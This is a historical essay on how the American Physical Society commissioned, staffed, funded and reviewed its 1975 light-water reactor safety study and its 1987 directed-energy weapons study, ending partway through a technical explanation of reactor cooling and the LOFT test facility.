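# Technical studies by professional societies as a form of scientist advocacy: the American Physical Society's reactor and missile defense reports, and what they suggest for AI

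## What a professional society's technical study is, and why physicists began to make them

A professional society's technical study is a report by experts whom the society appoints to answer stated technical questions that bear on a public dispute. The experts set out what scientists know, what they do not know, and what research would narrow the gap. They leave the choice of policy to others, and the society does not ask its members to vote on it. The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional society of physicists in the United States, published two well-known studies of this kind, one in 1975 on the safety of nuclear power reactors and another in 1987 on the laser and particle-beam weapons proposed for President Reagan's missile defense.

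The APS would once have attempted neither. Its constitution gave it a single purpose, "the advancement and diffusion of knowledge of physics". Casper (1974), in *Physicists and public policy*, recalled that for most of 75 years its officials read those words literally and kept to journals and meetings.

### Other ways into a public dispute

Scientists who wanted a hearing on a public question already had several routes around 1970.

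| Form | Who commissions it | Who pays | Who signs | What it may recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Its organizers | The organizers; costs are small | Individuals | Anything |
| Campaigning organization | Its own leaders | Members and donors | The organization | Any policy, and it may lobby for it |
| Government advisory committee | The agency that wants advice | The agency | The committee, often in confidence | Policy, to that agency |
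| National academy report | Usually a government agency | Usually that agency | An academy committee | Policy |
| Society's technical study | The society's governing body | Outside grants | The study group | Technical conclusions and further research |

A petition needs only an organizer and people willing to sign. During the APS meeting in Washington in April 1969, physicists visited the offices of more than sixty senators with petitions from physics departments against Safeguard, the antiballistic missile (ABM) system that the Nixon administration wanted to deploy. A senator can learn from a petition how many scientists object, but not much about whether they are right.

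Campaigning organizations do more of the analysis themselves, and they take sides. The Federation of American Scientists grew out of the postwar campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, and by the early 1970s it was finding expert witnesses to testify against weapons programs. *Advice and Dissent*, by the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974), credits those witnesses with helping to persuade Senator John Stennis, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, to refuse a 1971 request to expand Safeguard.

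Most scientists who influenced policy did so as government advisers. *Public-interest science* (Perl, Primack and von Hippel, 1974) counted about 1,500 committees of scientists advising the executive branch, either directly or through the National Research Council, the working arm of the national academies. Such committees can recommend policy, but Perl and colleagues criticized them as "other-directed" because they almost always answered questions from agencies and so did not take up questions that no agency wanted to ask.

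The society's study differs most in that scientists pick the question. Funding is a weaker distinction, since the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and licensed nuclear power, paid for the 1975 reactor study jointly with the National Science Foundation, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety* (1975).

### The quarrel over political positions

The APS had spoken out on a political matter at least once before the 1960s. In a 1948 public letter, it criticized the House Un-American Activities Committee for its attacks on Edward Condon, a former APS president who ran the National Bureau of Standards. *The American Physical Society's Defense of Human Rights* (Gerjuoy, 2015) quotes the *New York Times* on how odd this looked from a society that "prides itself on its aloofness". But the APS was defending one of its own, and it did not make a habit of such statements.

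The longer argument began over the Vietnam War. In 1967 Charles Schwartz, a nuclear theorist at Berkeley, sent the magazine *Physics Today* a letter urging physicists to oppose the war. The editors rejected it because it did not deal with "physics as physics" or "physicists as physicists". Schwartz then petitioned to amend the APS constitution so that one percent of the members could call a vote on "any issue of concern to the Society". The APS Council, the society's governing body, opposed the amendment and enclosed its reasons with the ballot. The members rejected it by three to one. Science for the People's *History of SESPA*, the radical wing's account, dates the vote to 1968 and treats it as evidence that scientists' own organizations contributed to the misuse of science.

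Casper collected members' objections. They argued that physicists have no special competence on social questions, that politics would dilute the meetings and journals, and that controversy could deprive physics of its federal funding and discredit the physicists who advised the government. They also said that anyone who wanted politics could join another organization. The objection about competence turned out to matter most, because it did not apply to technical subjects. Physicists know no more than other citizens about whether a war is just, but many of them know a good deal about weapons, reactors and energy, and a society that examined those would be keeping to its subject. The argument that defeated the Schwartz amendment therefore did not rule out technical studies as a form of public action.

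No one in the society acted on that for several more years. At the January 1969 meeting in New York, Schwartz and Martin Perl, of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, launched a group called Scientists for Social and Political Action. In April it led about 250 physicists on a march to the White House against the ABM. At the same meeting, a different Schwartz, Brian Schwartz of MIT, circulated a more modest petition for a new APS division on physics and society. The Council set up a committee, and a subcommittee under Joel Primack recommended the division. In August 1970 the Council agreed to poll the members, who approved overwhelmingly, and the Forum on Physics and Society began in January 1972. Primack had suggested "forum" because the executive secretary, William Havens, wanted to keep "division" for fields of physics.

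The Forum organized debates without taking sides, but the society's leadership was still nervous. Hafemeister, in *History of the APS Forum on Physics & Society*, recalls that the Council sent two senior members to sit in on the Forum's executive committee and make sure it did not embarrass the society.

In 1971 Robert March of the University of Wisconsin tried again to amend the society's constitution. His amendment would have widened the society's object to include "the quality of life for all people" and required it to avoid activities "judged to contribute harmfully to the welfare of mankind". Physicists who otherwise sympathized asked who would do the judging. The amendment failed by 4,388 votes to 3,579. The vote was far closer than the one on Schwartz's amendment, which suggests that by then a large minority wanted the society to do more than publish journals and hold meetings, even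 if nobody had found wording that most members would accept.

### The case for independent studies

Primack and Frank von Hippel, who had taught a Stanford workshop on technology policy together in 1969–70, had a proposal for what to do. In *Science*, they described how the executive branch exploited its scientific advisers for political advantage while concealing much of the information the advisers had provided (von Hippel and Primack 1972).

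*Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel's book of October 1974, described cases that included the supersonic transport, the ABM, the insecticide DDT, the herbicide 2,4,5-T, the sweetener cyclamate, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear power. In every case, they wrote, officials had ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice. Scientists' public statements and actions had affected the outcome much more than their confidential advice to officials.

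Their sample is questionable because the two chose disputes that had already become national controversies, which leaves out any case where an agency quietly took good advice. Nor were they outside observers, since Primack had been working on reactor safety with Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which had led the public criticism of the AEC. Their institutional argument is stronger than their tally of cases. An agency can withhold a study it commissions, and advice that nobody outside the agency has seen cannot inform a public debate.

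Primack and von Hippel also argued that volunteers put aside their research only for a crisis, when it is late to change course. They thought the AEC and the utilities might have saved themselves much grief if the wider technical community had reviewed reactor safety systems before construction of the large reactors of the day began. In their view, professional societies should organize open studies of good quality if the government would not.

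Physicists had two precedents, and neither had gone smoothly. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a federation of some 300 scientific and engineering societies, had sent its Herbicide Assessment Commission to South Vietnam in 1970 to examine the effects of the US Army's defoliation program. E. W. Pfeiffer, a Montana zoologist, had first asked for such a study in 1966, but the leadership held off for more than three years, during which the Army did most of the spraying. After the commission reported, its photographs of dead forest helped end the program. The American Chemical Society recruited experts in 1965 to write a handbook on pollution, expecting them to produce a draft in one or two sessions of two days each. An official of the society described the result as "a veritable Tower of Babel". The handbook came out in 1969 after eight revisions and sold more than 50,000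 copies.

The first APS studies were already under way when *Advice and Dissent* was published, so the book records the reasoning behind them but cannot have prompted them. The reactor study came partly out of a seminar at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Primack spoke on reactor safety. Primack recalled in 2016 that the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was in the audience, did not think there was a problem and asked him to explain it on a long walk in the woods. In August 1973 an APS planning committee met for a week at Los Alamos, where the two men drafted the proposal. The Council approved it that October. Casper gave much of the credit to von Hippel, who later joined the study group. The Los Alamos committee also proposed studies of radiation damage in materials and of efficient energy use, which groups of physicists took up in the summer of 1974.

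### Who decides: POPA and the Council

The society was improvising its procedures. In February 1974 the Council adopted guidelines, drafted by the APS president, Wolfgang Panofsky, that allowed the president to comment on legislation when Congress asked. Within weeks Panofsky wrote to two senators about the reorganization of federal energy research. Casper thought this was a mistake because readers would take the letters as an official APS position, and Charles Schwartz objected to one person speaking for everybody. That June the Council's executive and budget committees met in Salt Lake City and considered a standing committee on public affairs.

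The result was the Panel on Public Affairs (POPA), which first met on 2–3 March 1975 under Philip Morse of MIT. Physics Today's *POPA takes its first steps* (1975) reports that the panel's early business included a subcommittee to write rules for financing, supervising and endorsing studies. A chronology in APS News' *Consciousness Raising* (2000) lists reactor safety among the subjects for which POPA convened experts, but POPA cannot have originated the 1975 reactor safety study, because the Council had authorized it some seventeen months before the panel first met.

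Under the arrangement that emerged, members and APS units suggest topics, POPA develops and recommends proposals, and the Council authorizes major studies. When a study group has finished, the Council decides whether to release the report, with advice from POPA and from a separate review committee that the Council appoints, according to APS's *Reports & Studies*. The members do not vote at any stage. From about 1990, the Council also let POPA produce smaller reports and accept them by itself. Today, according to APS's *Panel on Public Affairs Reports*, all of them undergo outside peer review and need Council approval.

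A report has a different standing without the Council's approval, even when APS members write it. In the 1980s and early 1990s the Forum sponsored three book-length studies, on civil defense, land-based missiles and energy. Each carried a notice that the APS had "neither reviewed nor approved this study".

### The two studies and their successors

The 1975 study addressed a dispute about emergency cooling in reactors. If a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In 1972, UCS scientists published articles questioning whether the systems in American reactors would work. The AEC and the industry, both heavily committed to the technology, defended them. On 28 April 1975, a group under Harold Lewis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported to the society that it had found no basis for "substantial short-range concern" about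 accidents. It also found no satisfactory quantitative treatment of the main safety questions, and judged that a major accident would probably harm more people than earlier estimates had implied. Physics Today printed the group's summary, which called for a larger and partly redirected program of safety research.

The second dispute began with President Reagan's speech of 23 March 1983, in which he called on scientists to develop a system that could intercept ballistic missiles in flight. The program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, divided scientists, and the society gave this division as its reason for acting, according to Physics Today's *Executive Summary and Major Conclusions* (1987). Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories, both laser physicists, led a 21-month study of directed-energy weapons, which damage their targets with laser or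 particle beams. In its report, released by the APS in April 1987, the study group estimated that even in the best circumstances the country would need a decade or more of intensive research before it could make an informed decision about such weapons. "We did not say whether it will work because we don't know," Patel said at a press conference (Physics Today, 1987).

Primack singles out three of the society's other large studies, two on energy efficiency (1975 and 2008) and one on boost-phase missile defense (2004), which means intercepting missiles while their rockets are still burning.

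### A report that recommends no policy

The physicists behind these changes were already disagreeing about what a study was for before the reactor group had reported. They set out their views in *The APS and Public Affairs* (1974), an issue of the Forum on Physics and Society's newsletter devoted to the question. Primack wanted the APS to make technical studies and take no stands. He said the reactor report should identify what was certain and what was not, and should not say whether the country ought to build reactors faster or stop building them.

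Some of Primack's reasons were matters of principle. Public issues depend on values, on which physicists have no special authority, and becoming known for a political position would compromise a society's technical judgment. He also gave a practical reason, which was that governments and newspapers pay little attention to professional societies' political pronouncements, whereas sound technical studies "are likely to be quite influential". This is in tension with the reasons of principle, because if a study that recommends no policy influences policy more than a resolution would, then withholding the recommendation is partly a way of gaining influence.

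Casper also opposed an official APS position, but he wanted more open argument than a single report allows. In the ABM debate, experts had testified on both sides, and a congressional staff member concluded that they had "cancelled each other". Casper proposed a committee to write the key questions on an issue and press advocates of each view to answer them in public.

Panofsky doubted that Primack's distinction could be maintained. He replied that choosing a topic and staffing a study already "involve many judgmental or even political factors". The reactor study supports his point, since it began with a proposal from people who worried about reactors. Panofsky also thought that a society would serve the public less well if it declined to reach definite conclusions.

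Outsiders never paid much attention to the distinction. Gwynne (1987) reported on the release of the directed-energy study in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* and concluded that people almost inevitably read every action connected with such a report politically. The society itself has since become more willing to use the word "advocacy". In February 2012 the APS newspaper described POPA as an important part of the society's "advocacy arm", and the panel's reports now offer what the APS calls "actionable recommendations to Congress and federal government agencies".

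## How the studies were commissioned, staffed, paid for and reviewed

Panofsky had argued that choosing a topic and staffing a study already involve political judgment. The APS did both for each study and made different choices the second time. The government paid for the reactor study, and three senior physicists both supervised the work and reviewed the result. For the directed-energy study, the APS raised private money and appointed a separate review committee. But it also wanted its experts to see secret research, which gave the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the missile defense program, control over when the report came out and some of its contents.

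| Step | Reactor safety, 1975 | Directed-energy weapons, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Council authorization | October 1973 | November 1983 |
| Early target for the report | End of October 1974 | Fall 1985 |
| Release | 28 April 1975 | 23 April 1987 |
| Authorization to release | 18 months | 41 months |
| Study group | 12 people | 17 people, including an executive officer and a consultant |
| From universities | 5 | 8 |
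| From government-funded laboratories and the military | 2 | 6 |
| From companies and nonprofit contractors | 5 | 3 |
| Money | AEC and National Science Foundation | Carnegie Corporation, MacArthur Foundation and APS |
| Security clearance | No step for it in the schedule | Nearly seven months |
| Reviewers | 3, who also supervised the study | 6, separate from the study group |

### The charge

Harold Lewis's group had to assess the technical safety of light-water reactors, the water-cooled type in commercial use in the United States. According to Physics Today, its members excluded waste disposal, safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material and the rest of the fuel cycle. They also did not ask whether the country needed nuclear power. Because they did not compare reactors with other energy sources, they made no recommendation on which reactor program the country should follow.

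WASH-1400, the AEC's own Reactor Safety Study, estimated the chances of a core-melt accident in a 1974 draft. The APS group's most awkward omission was that it did not check those probabilities, which it lacked the resources to do. Because risk depends on both the likelihood of an accident and the harm it does, the group could conclude from recalculating the harm that a given release of radioactivity would hurt more people than the AEC thought, but not how much danger reactors posed to the public. The members still went beyond the limits of their review by writing that they had no confidence in the absolute values of the AEC's probabilities. They had not reviewed the calculations and based this judgment on their general experience with very rare events.

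The APS set out the charge for the directed-energy study in its grant proposal, part of which accompanies the executive summary by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*. The group had to examine the physics of intense laser and particle beams: how to produce them, how they spread or become unstable over thousands of kilometers, what they do to a target, and which limits are fundamental. It also had to judge whether engineers could build full-scale components for use on the ground or in space, with emphasis on the next decade. It was to estimate how such components would perform against representative targets, without evaluating any particular weapon system in detail. It had to produce an unclassified report that other scientists and the public could use.

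The finished report is narrower than the proposal. The APS had told the foundations to expect order-of-magnitude cost estimates, some comparison with projectile weapons, and attention to treaty limits on field tests, but the group estimated no costs and left out arms control. It named battle-management software as an important problem but did not analyze it in detail. It considered kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it, only where they would support lasers and beams. But the group went further than planned on X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. The proposal had excluded them as "an inherently classified subject", but a subcommittee reviewed progress on these lasers, and the report includes conclusions about them.

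George Pake of Xerox, who chaired the review committee, defended the omissions in a letter to the Council. He wrote that nobody knew enough about the eventual hardware to estimate its cost accurately, and that the group could not judge how well SDIO was running a largely secret program. He conceded that the problems of joining separate components into a working defense, which the group had described but not quantified, might matter most.

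Excluding kinetic weapons made the study less relevant over time. While the group was working, SDIO shifted its short-term plans toward those weapons and left lasers and particle beams mainly to distinguish warheads from decoys. The APS Council had chosen the subject in 1983, when directed-energy weapons seemed central to the program. By 1987, the group had spent most of its effort on a role for them that SDIO had postponed. The narrow scope kept the group within its competence, but it also tied the study to the program as it stood in 1983.

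### The members

Von Hippel organized the reactor study during a one-year fellowship at the National Academy of Sciences, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART1* (2021). Five of the twelve members worked at universities: Lewis at Santa Barbara, David Dorfan at Santa Cruz, Richard Muller and George Smoot at Berkeley, and von Hippel at Princeton. Two came from AEC-funded national laboratories, Robert Budnitz from Lawrence Berkeley and Albert Castleman from Brookhaven. The others were Richard Garwin of IBM, Charles Hebel of Xerox, Theodore Taylor of International Research and Technology, Fred Finlayson of the Aerospace Corporation and Spurgeon Keeny of MITRE. Aerospace and MITRE were nonprofit government contractors.

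Nobody on that list worked for a company that built reactors or a utility that ran them, so opponents of nuclear power could not easily accuse the group of speaking for the industry. An engineer, though, might have asked how much practical experience the group had with reactors. The industry's defenders could also have pointed to von Hippel, who had just co-written *Advice and Dissent*.

Twelve years later the society included people from the weapons program in the study group. Eight of the seventeen members came from universities: Bloembergen of Harvard, Abraham Hertzberg of Washington, Thomas Marshall of Columbia, Edwin Salpeter of Cornell, Jeremiah Sullivan of Illinois, James Wyant of Arizona, Amnon Yariv of Caltech and Richard Zare of Stanford. Five worked for the armed forces or for laboratories that did military research: Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Robert Clem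 and Bruce Miller of Sandia, Walter Morrow of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Thomas Johnson of the US Military Academy. Andrew Sessler came from Lawrence Berkeley. Three came from industry: Patel, who invented the carbon dioxide laser; Hebel, the executive officer; and Alex Glass of KMS Fusion, the principal consultant.

Including insiders had practical advantages. Any competent physicist could calculate the laser power needed to destroy a missile, but much of the information about how well existing lasers worked was secret, and the people who had it worked in or close to the program. Their names would also make the report harder to dismiss in a dispute that had already turned bitter. In May 1985, three months after the group first met, the Union of Concerned Scientists bought a full-page newspaper advertisement against SDI. It had by then signed up about 1,000 scientists, 54 of them Nobel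 laureates, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. Garwin, who had served on the reactor study, helped present the campaign to the press and did not join the new group. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Laboratories, refused to sign because he thought scientists should wait for the data before taking sides.

The insiders did not protect the report from accusations of bias. Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who both worked on strategic defense, told House Republicans in May 1987 that they were perplexed to see colleagues from SDI research behind such a pessimistic summary. In their statement, which is part of SDIO's collection of responses to the study, *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), they suggested that the members had expected missile defense to be very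 difficult and so had not checked results that agreed with their intuition. Wood also charged that some members and reviewers opposed SDI or had reservations in private. Canavan distanced himself from this charge, telling Physics Today (1987) that "the fault is not in the panel's politics but in its math."

An opponent of SDI could have made the opposite complaint. According to a 1985 letter in MIT's student newspaper, SDI supported about a quarter of Lincoln Laboratory's research. The study group included people from such laboratories, and its conclusion that the country needed a decade or more of intensive research did not threaten their funding. That does not make the conclusion wrong, and the university members signed it too. But the society had people with different interests write a single report, rather than finding people who had none.

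Richard Wilson of Harvard, who had chaired another APS study, on reactor accidents, called the directed-energy weapons (DEW) study "a consensus report" in a letter that ran alongside Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues (1987), *The APS Council and the DEW study*. Members were still free to emphasize different points. The day after the report's release, Avizonis told the *Albuquerque Tribune* that the group had found a great deal of engineering difficulty but nothing in basic science that ruled the weapons out. He also thought that giving a ten-year figure for developing the technology was a huge overgeneralization, because its components were at such different stages and the group had not tried to estimate the time in much detail.

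### The money

The AEC helped pay for the reactor study, an apparent conflict of interest because the study examined the agency's own safety research. However, the AEC had not chosen the question, and Lewis's group criticized both its calculations and its research program. The group also called for much more spending on safety research, which a funding agency might have welcomed, but the AEC no longer existed by the time the report came out.

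The APS avoided government funding for its 1987 report on directed-energy weapons. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, had offered to try to arrange federal support, but the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation gave $200,000 each and the APS paid the rest, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. Although the society's press release stressed that all the money was private, the APS still needed the government's permission to publish.

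### Access and clearance

The Council authorized the directed-energy study in November 1983, hoping that the study's members would see classified information and still produce an unclassified report by the fall of 1985. On 12 December 1983 Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, wrote to Hebel, then vice chairman of POPA, to endorse an independent and impartial study. DeLauer thought it could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims", and he evidently expected it to persuade physicists to support those aims.

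The society had assembled the group by November 1984. The group first met at a New York hotel over Washington's Birthday weekend in February 1985, and by then its members aimed to release the report in April 1986. By June 1985 Keyworth and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the director of SDIO, had promised to cooperate. Government agencies, national laboratories and contractors gave the group extensive help.

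Because the study group had access to secret information, officials could not dismiss its conclusions as they usually can those of outside critics of weapons programs, by saying the critics would think differently if they knew the secret facts. Pake assured the Council that no existing information withheld from the public would invalidate the study's basic conclusions. The society's executive secretary, William Havens, overstated this access when he advertised the report as based on "full access to all the facts", and a former Los Alamos physicist wrote to *Physics Today* asking for a full refund if the Soviets had not disclosed their plans.

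In exchange for access, the group had to submit its text for security review. It finished a draft in June 1986 and gave it to the review committee, which wanted a more polished version before the government saw it. On 25 September the group sent Abrahamson a report it considered unclassified, with more than 800 double-spaced pages and over 100 figures and tables. In December SDIO replied that it considered about half of the report classified.

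Just before Christmas the group met SDIO officials and went through the report paragraph by paragraph. Each member then took sections to rewrite. They often kept a point by replacing the official figure with their own calculation or a reference to the open literature. Oddly, classification rules may let a physicist publish a number that he can derive or find in a magazine, even when they forbid him to repeat it from a briefing.

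The revised report went back to SDIO, and at the end of January SDIO's Louis Marquet told a physics meeting in San Francisco that it would probably be out in a couple of weeks. It took longer because lawyers and classification officials at SDIO, the State Department, the Department of Energy, the three armed services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense all read it. The services alone took at least a month. One member of the group told Physics Today that some SDIO staff had to push the bureaucracy hard to get the report out, so the delay was not simply an attempt by SDIO to suppress unfavorable findings.

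On 21 March 1987 Patel received a version that the study group and the review committee both rejected, because it left out many passages they thought were crucial to the report's integrity. Patel negotiated with SDIO and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, who restored some of the material. On 10 April they asked for a few last changes and approved the release. The society then rushed the typesetting to release the report at its spring meeting in Crystal City, Virginia, on 23 April.

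The study took 41 months from authorization to release: 15 to assemble the group and hold its first meeting, 16 to produce the draft, three to revise it before submission, and seven for security clearance and final printing. The reactor study took 18 months, but it also ran late. In June 1974, Physics Today (1974) described a plan for a few days of meetings each month, a summer study of three or four weeks at Los Alamos in August, and a final report by the end of October. Lewis's group missed that date by six months, although security review played no part in the delay.

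Patel told physicists at the spring meeting that the directed-energy study had taken 21 months from its start to its release, "the gestation period of an elephant". Counting back from April 1987 gives a start in July 1985, which leaves out the time the society spent finding members, money and official cooperation, as well as the group's first five months of meetings. He most likely counted from when the classified briefings began in earnest, since July 1985 comes just after Keyworth and Abrahamson had promised their help and just before Canavan briefed the group in August. The society's press release used a different starting point and described an 18-month study that ended when the group submitted its report in September 1986.

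Pake told the Council that the deletions were significant but affected a minuscule fraction of the material. In his view, the only significant loss was a detailed discussion of some of the countermeasures that the Soviet Union could use to defeat SDI. The cuts therefore probably made the published report slightly more favorable to the program than the version the group had submitted.

The delay did more damage. SDIO complained in April 1987 that the report described the technology as it stood when the group prepared it, and that researchers had made significant progress since. But for nearly seven months of that period, SDIO and other agencies had been reviewing the report or it was being revised to satisfy them. The classification rules also changed during the review, and the editing that followed left an error in the executive summary about the power of chemical lasers. The APS Council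 had also been waiting for the study before making its own statement on SDI, which it adopted the day after the report came out. Val Fitch, the APS president, explained in his reply to Avizonis and colleagues that the Council met infrequently and happened to meet shortly after the Pentagon approved the release.

### Review

The APS reviewed both studies differently from a journal, whose editor sends a paper to referees, usually anonymous, and can refuse to publish it until they are satisfied. For the reactor study, Panofsky, Hans Bethe of Cornell and Victor Weisskopf of MIT formed what the society called a steering-review committee, which supervised the study's general conduct and then reviewed its final report. They were eminent and well able to spot a bad argument, but they were partly judging the results of their own supervision.

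After the Council accepted the report, Lewis and four members of the group presented it to the public, according to Physics Today's *Reactor study captures interest in diverse sectors*. *Reviews of Modern Physics*, the society's journal for long survey articles, published the whole report as a supplement. The journal lists the manuscript as received on 28 April, the day of the release, so any checking it did after that could not have stopped the report from becoming public.

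For the directed-energy study, the society separated supervision from review. Pake's committee consisted of Michael May of Livermore, Panofsky, Arthur Schawlow of Stanford, Charles Townes of Berkeley and Herbert York of the University of California in La Jolla. It sent back the draft in June 1986 and, in March 1987, joined the study group in rejecting the version the Pentagon had cut.

The review committee also had ties to the study group. Schawlow had shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physics with Bloembergen. Pake and Hebel worked for the same company. The group's executive summary cites a private communication from Townes on the size of telescope mirrors. Such connections are hard to avoid among senior people in one field, but a journal editor would try to avoid them. The committee also had little time to review the amended report. It received photocopies after 10 April, Pake sent his letter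 to the Council on 20 April, and the Council adopted the report the next day.

Wood and Canavan said the Council had chosen not to have the report peer-reviewed. They objected that the six reviewers were not anonymous and that none had worked on these technologies for at least 25 years. They also said that two reviewers were on record as opponents of SDI and two others had privately voiced deep reservations, which they compared to a trial in which two-thirds of the jury had already decided to convict.

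Their complaint about prejudice was weak. They did not name the two reviewers who had supposedly confided in them, so nobody could check the claim, and they would have failed their own test of impartiality because they worked full-time on strategic defense research. Their complaint about expertise was stronger. Townes and Schawlow had done much of the founding work on lasers, but the disputed numbers concerned particular devices and missiles, and a senior physicist who knows the principles may not know the latest test results.

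The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, routinely asks the people it is investigating to comment on its findings, and prints their responses. Wood and Canavan also argued that the APS could have done something similar by asking SDIO for technical comments while SDIO was checking the report for secrets, but it did not. *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) reports that SDIO maintained it had commented only on classification and that the content was the society's responsibility. The office with the most current figures had therefore read the report paragraph by paragraph, but nobody had asked it whether the figures were right. The society had reason to be wary, because SDIO could already delay the report and might have used technical comments to delay it further. Setting a deadline for SDIO's comments and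 printing them beside the report would have limited that danger.

*Reviews of Modern Physics* published the directed-energy report too, as a supplement to its July 1987 issue. The society had been selling preprints since April, so the journal again could not hold the report back. Frederick Seitz, a former APS president who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, asked the editor about printing a critique alongside the report and got the impression that this was unlikely. The physicist Edward Teller later complained that the society had refused such papers. Bloembergen answered in a letter to *The Scientist* that critics had always been free to submit manuscripts. The two accounts are compatible, because Seitz and Teller wanted critiques published with the report, while Bloembergen was describing the ordinary right to submit a paper.

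The report got some of its most detailed checking after its release. Canavan went through it looking for mistakes and told Physics Today, "I think of myself as a reviewer." He had found the inconsistency about chemical lasers that the study group, Pake's committee and the Council had missed, and the group corrected it in the journal version.

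## The 1975 reactor safety study: what it examined and found

The reactors that Harold Lewis's group examined make electricity much as a coal plant does, by boiling water and sending the steam through a turbine, but their heat comes from splitting uranium atoms. "Light water" is ordinary water, which cools the uranium fuel and keeps the chain reaction going.

### How a reactor can overheat

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published in final form by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, describes a typical plant of the period. The NRC had taken over reactor regulation from the AEC that January. The plant's core holds about 100 tons of uranium in metal rods half an inch thick and 12 feet long. The rods are grouped into several hundred bundles inside a large steel vessel full of water. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps this water liquid as it flows through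 steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. In a boiling-water reactor, the steam forms in the vessel itself. Neither type can explode like an atom bomb, because only 3 to 5 percent of the uranium is the kind a weapon needs.

The danger comes from the radioactive fragments that the split atoms leave in the fuel. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting neutron-absorbing rods (a rapid shutdown called a scram), but the fragments keep decaying and giving off heat. At first this decay heat is about 7 percent of full power. A large plant that generates about 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,300 megawatts of heat, so just after a shutdown it must still remove more than 200 megawatts of heat.

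In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that should carry this heat away escapes, much of it as steam. The emergency core-cooling system then has little time to pump in fresh water, because the metal around the uranium, once hot enough, reacts with steam and releases still more heat. The NRC limited that metal to 2,200°F, and the fuel melts at about 5,000°F.

If the emergency system fails too, the last barrier is the containment, a nearly leaktight building around the reactor. Water sprays and filters inside it trap radioactive material. The NRC did not expect the building to survive a melted core indefinitely. Steam and gas might burst it, or the molten fuel might melt through the concrete floor. But even a few hours' delay would help, since much of the radioactive material would settle on surfaces inside.

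Besides pipe breaks, engineers worry about transients, which are disturbances, such as a sudden change in pressure, that require the reactor to shut down. A transient can melt the core if the shutdown or the removal of decay heat fails.

### The main finding and its two halves

The group found no basis for short-range concern, but it also found no satisfactory quantitative treatment of the main safety questions. Newspaper readers could easily mistake either half of this finding for the whole.

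The group based the reassuring half of its findings on the industry's record and the care that had gone into the plants. No commercial light-water reactor had released a large amount of radioactivity. The group studied one possible disaster in detail, a sudden rupture of the reactor's steel vessel, and thought it unlikely to be an important cause of accidents as long as manufacturers and inspectors kept up their standards. Inspectors had found cracked pipes and failed valves in working plants. The group treated these as evidence of poor manufacture or design, but also as evidence that the safety system caught defects in time.

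The other half covered much more than emergency cooling. According to the group's summary in Physics Today, too little was known about what a transient would do in the very unlikely event that the reactor failed to scram. The diesel generators that supply emergency power were a recognized weak point. No containment had yet been exposed to a large release, accidental or deliberate. *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975), a digest of the full study in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, the FAS Public Interest Report, adds that operators' mistakes caused 15 percent of abnormal occurrences and that the group could find no objective measurements of whether quality assurance worked.

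The group also disliked the way the government licensed reactors. A manufacturer had to show that its design could survive certain highly stylized "design-basis accidents", and the group feared that other accidents got too little attention as a result. The rule also discouraged improvements, because a manufacturer that added a new safety device had reason to fear that regulators would treat the device's failure as one more accident to guard against.

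The group was not worried about the short term, even though nobody could calculate the risk. Part of its confidence came from the record of American plants, which had run for about 200 reactor-years (the operating years of all the reactors added together) without melting any fuel. That record was weak evidence on its own, because if the true chance of a melt had been 1 in 200 per reactor-year, there would still have been a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none. The rest of the group's confidence came from its members' judgment of the designs and of the people who built and ran the plants.

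The qualifier "short-range" also mattered. The roughly 50 plants then operating would add 500 reactor-years in a decade. At the draft WASH-1400 estimate of 6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 3 percent, or about 25 percent if the estimate were ten times too low. The industry was planning hundreds of reactors, so an uncertainty that the country could accept for ten years would become harder to accept later. The group expected that an improved research program could produce a much better quantitative assessment within that decade.

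### Why a small test reactor could not settle the argument

To answer the question about emergency cooling, the AEC planned for engineers to first study one process at a time, such as the flow of heat from a hot rod into steam. They would put the results into computer codes, test the codes against an actual loss of coolant in a small reactor, and then use them to predict what would happen in a large one. The small reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, produced 55 megawatts of heat, one sixtieth of the output of the plant it represented.

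Nobody had yet completed an experimental test of the emergency system, and nobody would test it by breaking a main pipe in a working power station. LOFT was therefore the closest the AEC would get to testing it in a real accident, and its value depended on how well it imitated a large reactor.

LOFT's designers could copy some features of a large plant directly. Tests would start at typical pressures and temperatures, and the fuel rods and the channels between them were as wide as those in a large plant. The designers chose the size of the break so that the coolant would escape in about the same time. They also tried to keep the volume of coolant in proportion to power, because this determines how much water is available to absorb each megawatt. A table from the study, printed in Physics Today, lets readers compare LOFT with a large pressurized-water reactor.

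| Part of the cooling system | Share of total volume, large reactor | Share of total volume, LOFT | Cubic feet per megawatt, large reactor | Cubic feet per megawatt, LOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel | 0.380 | 0.366 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| Steam generators | 0.352 | 0.252 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Coolant pumps | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
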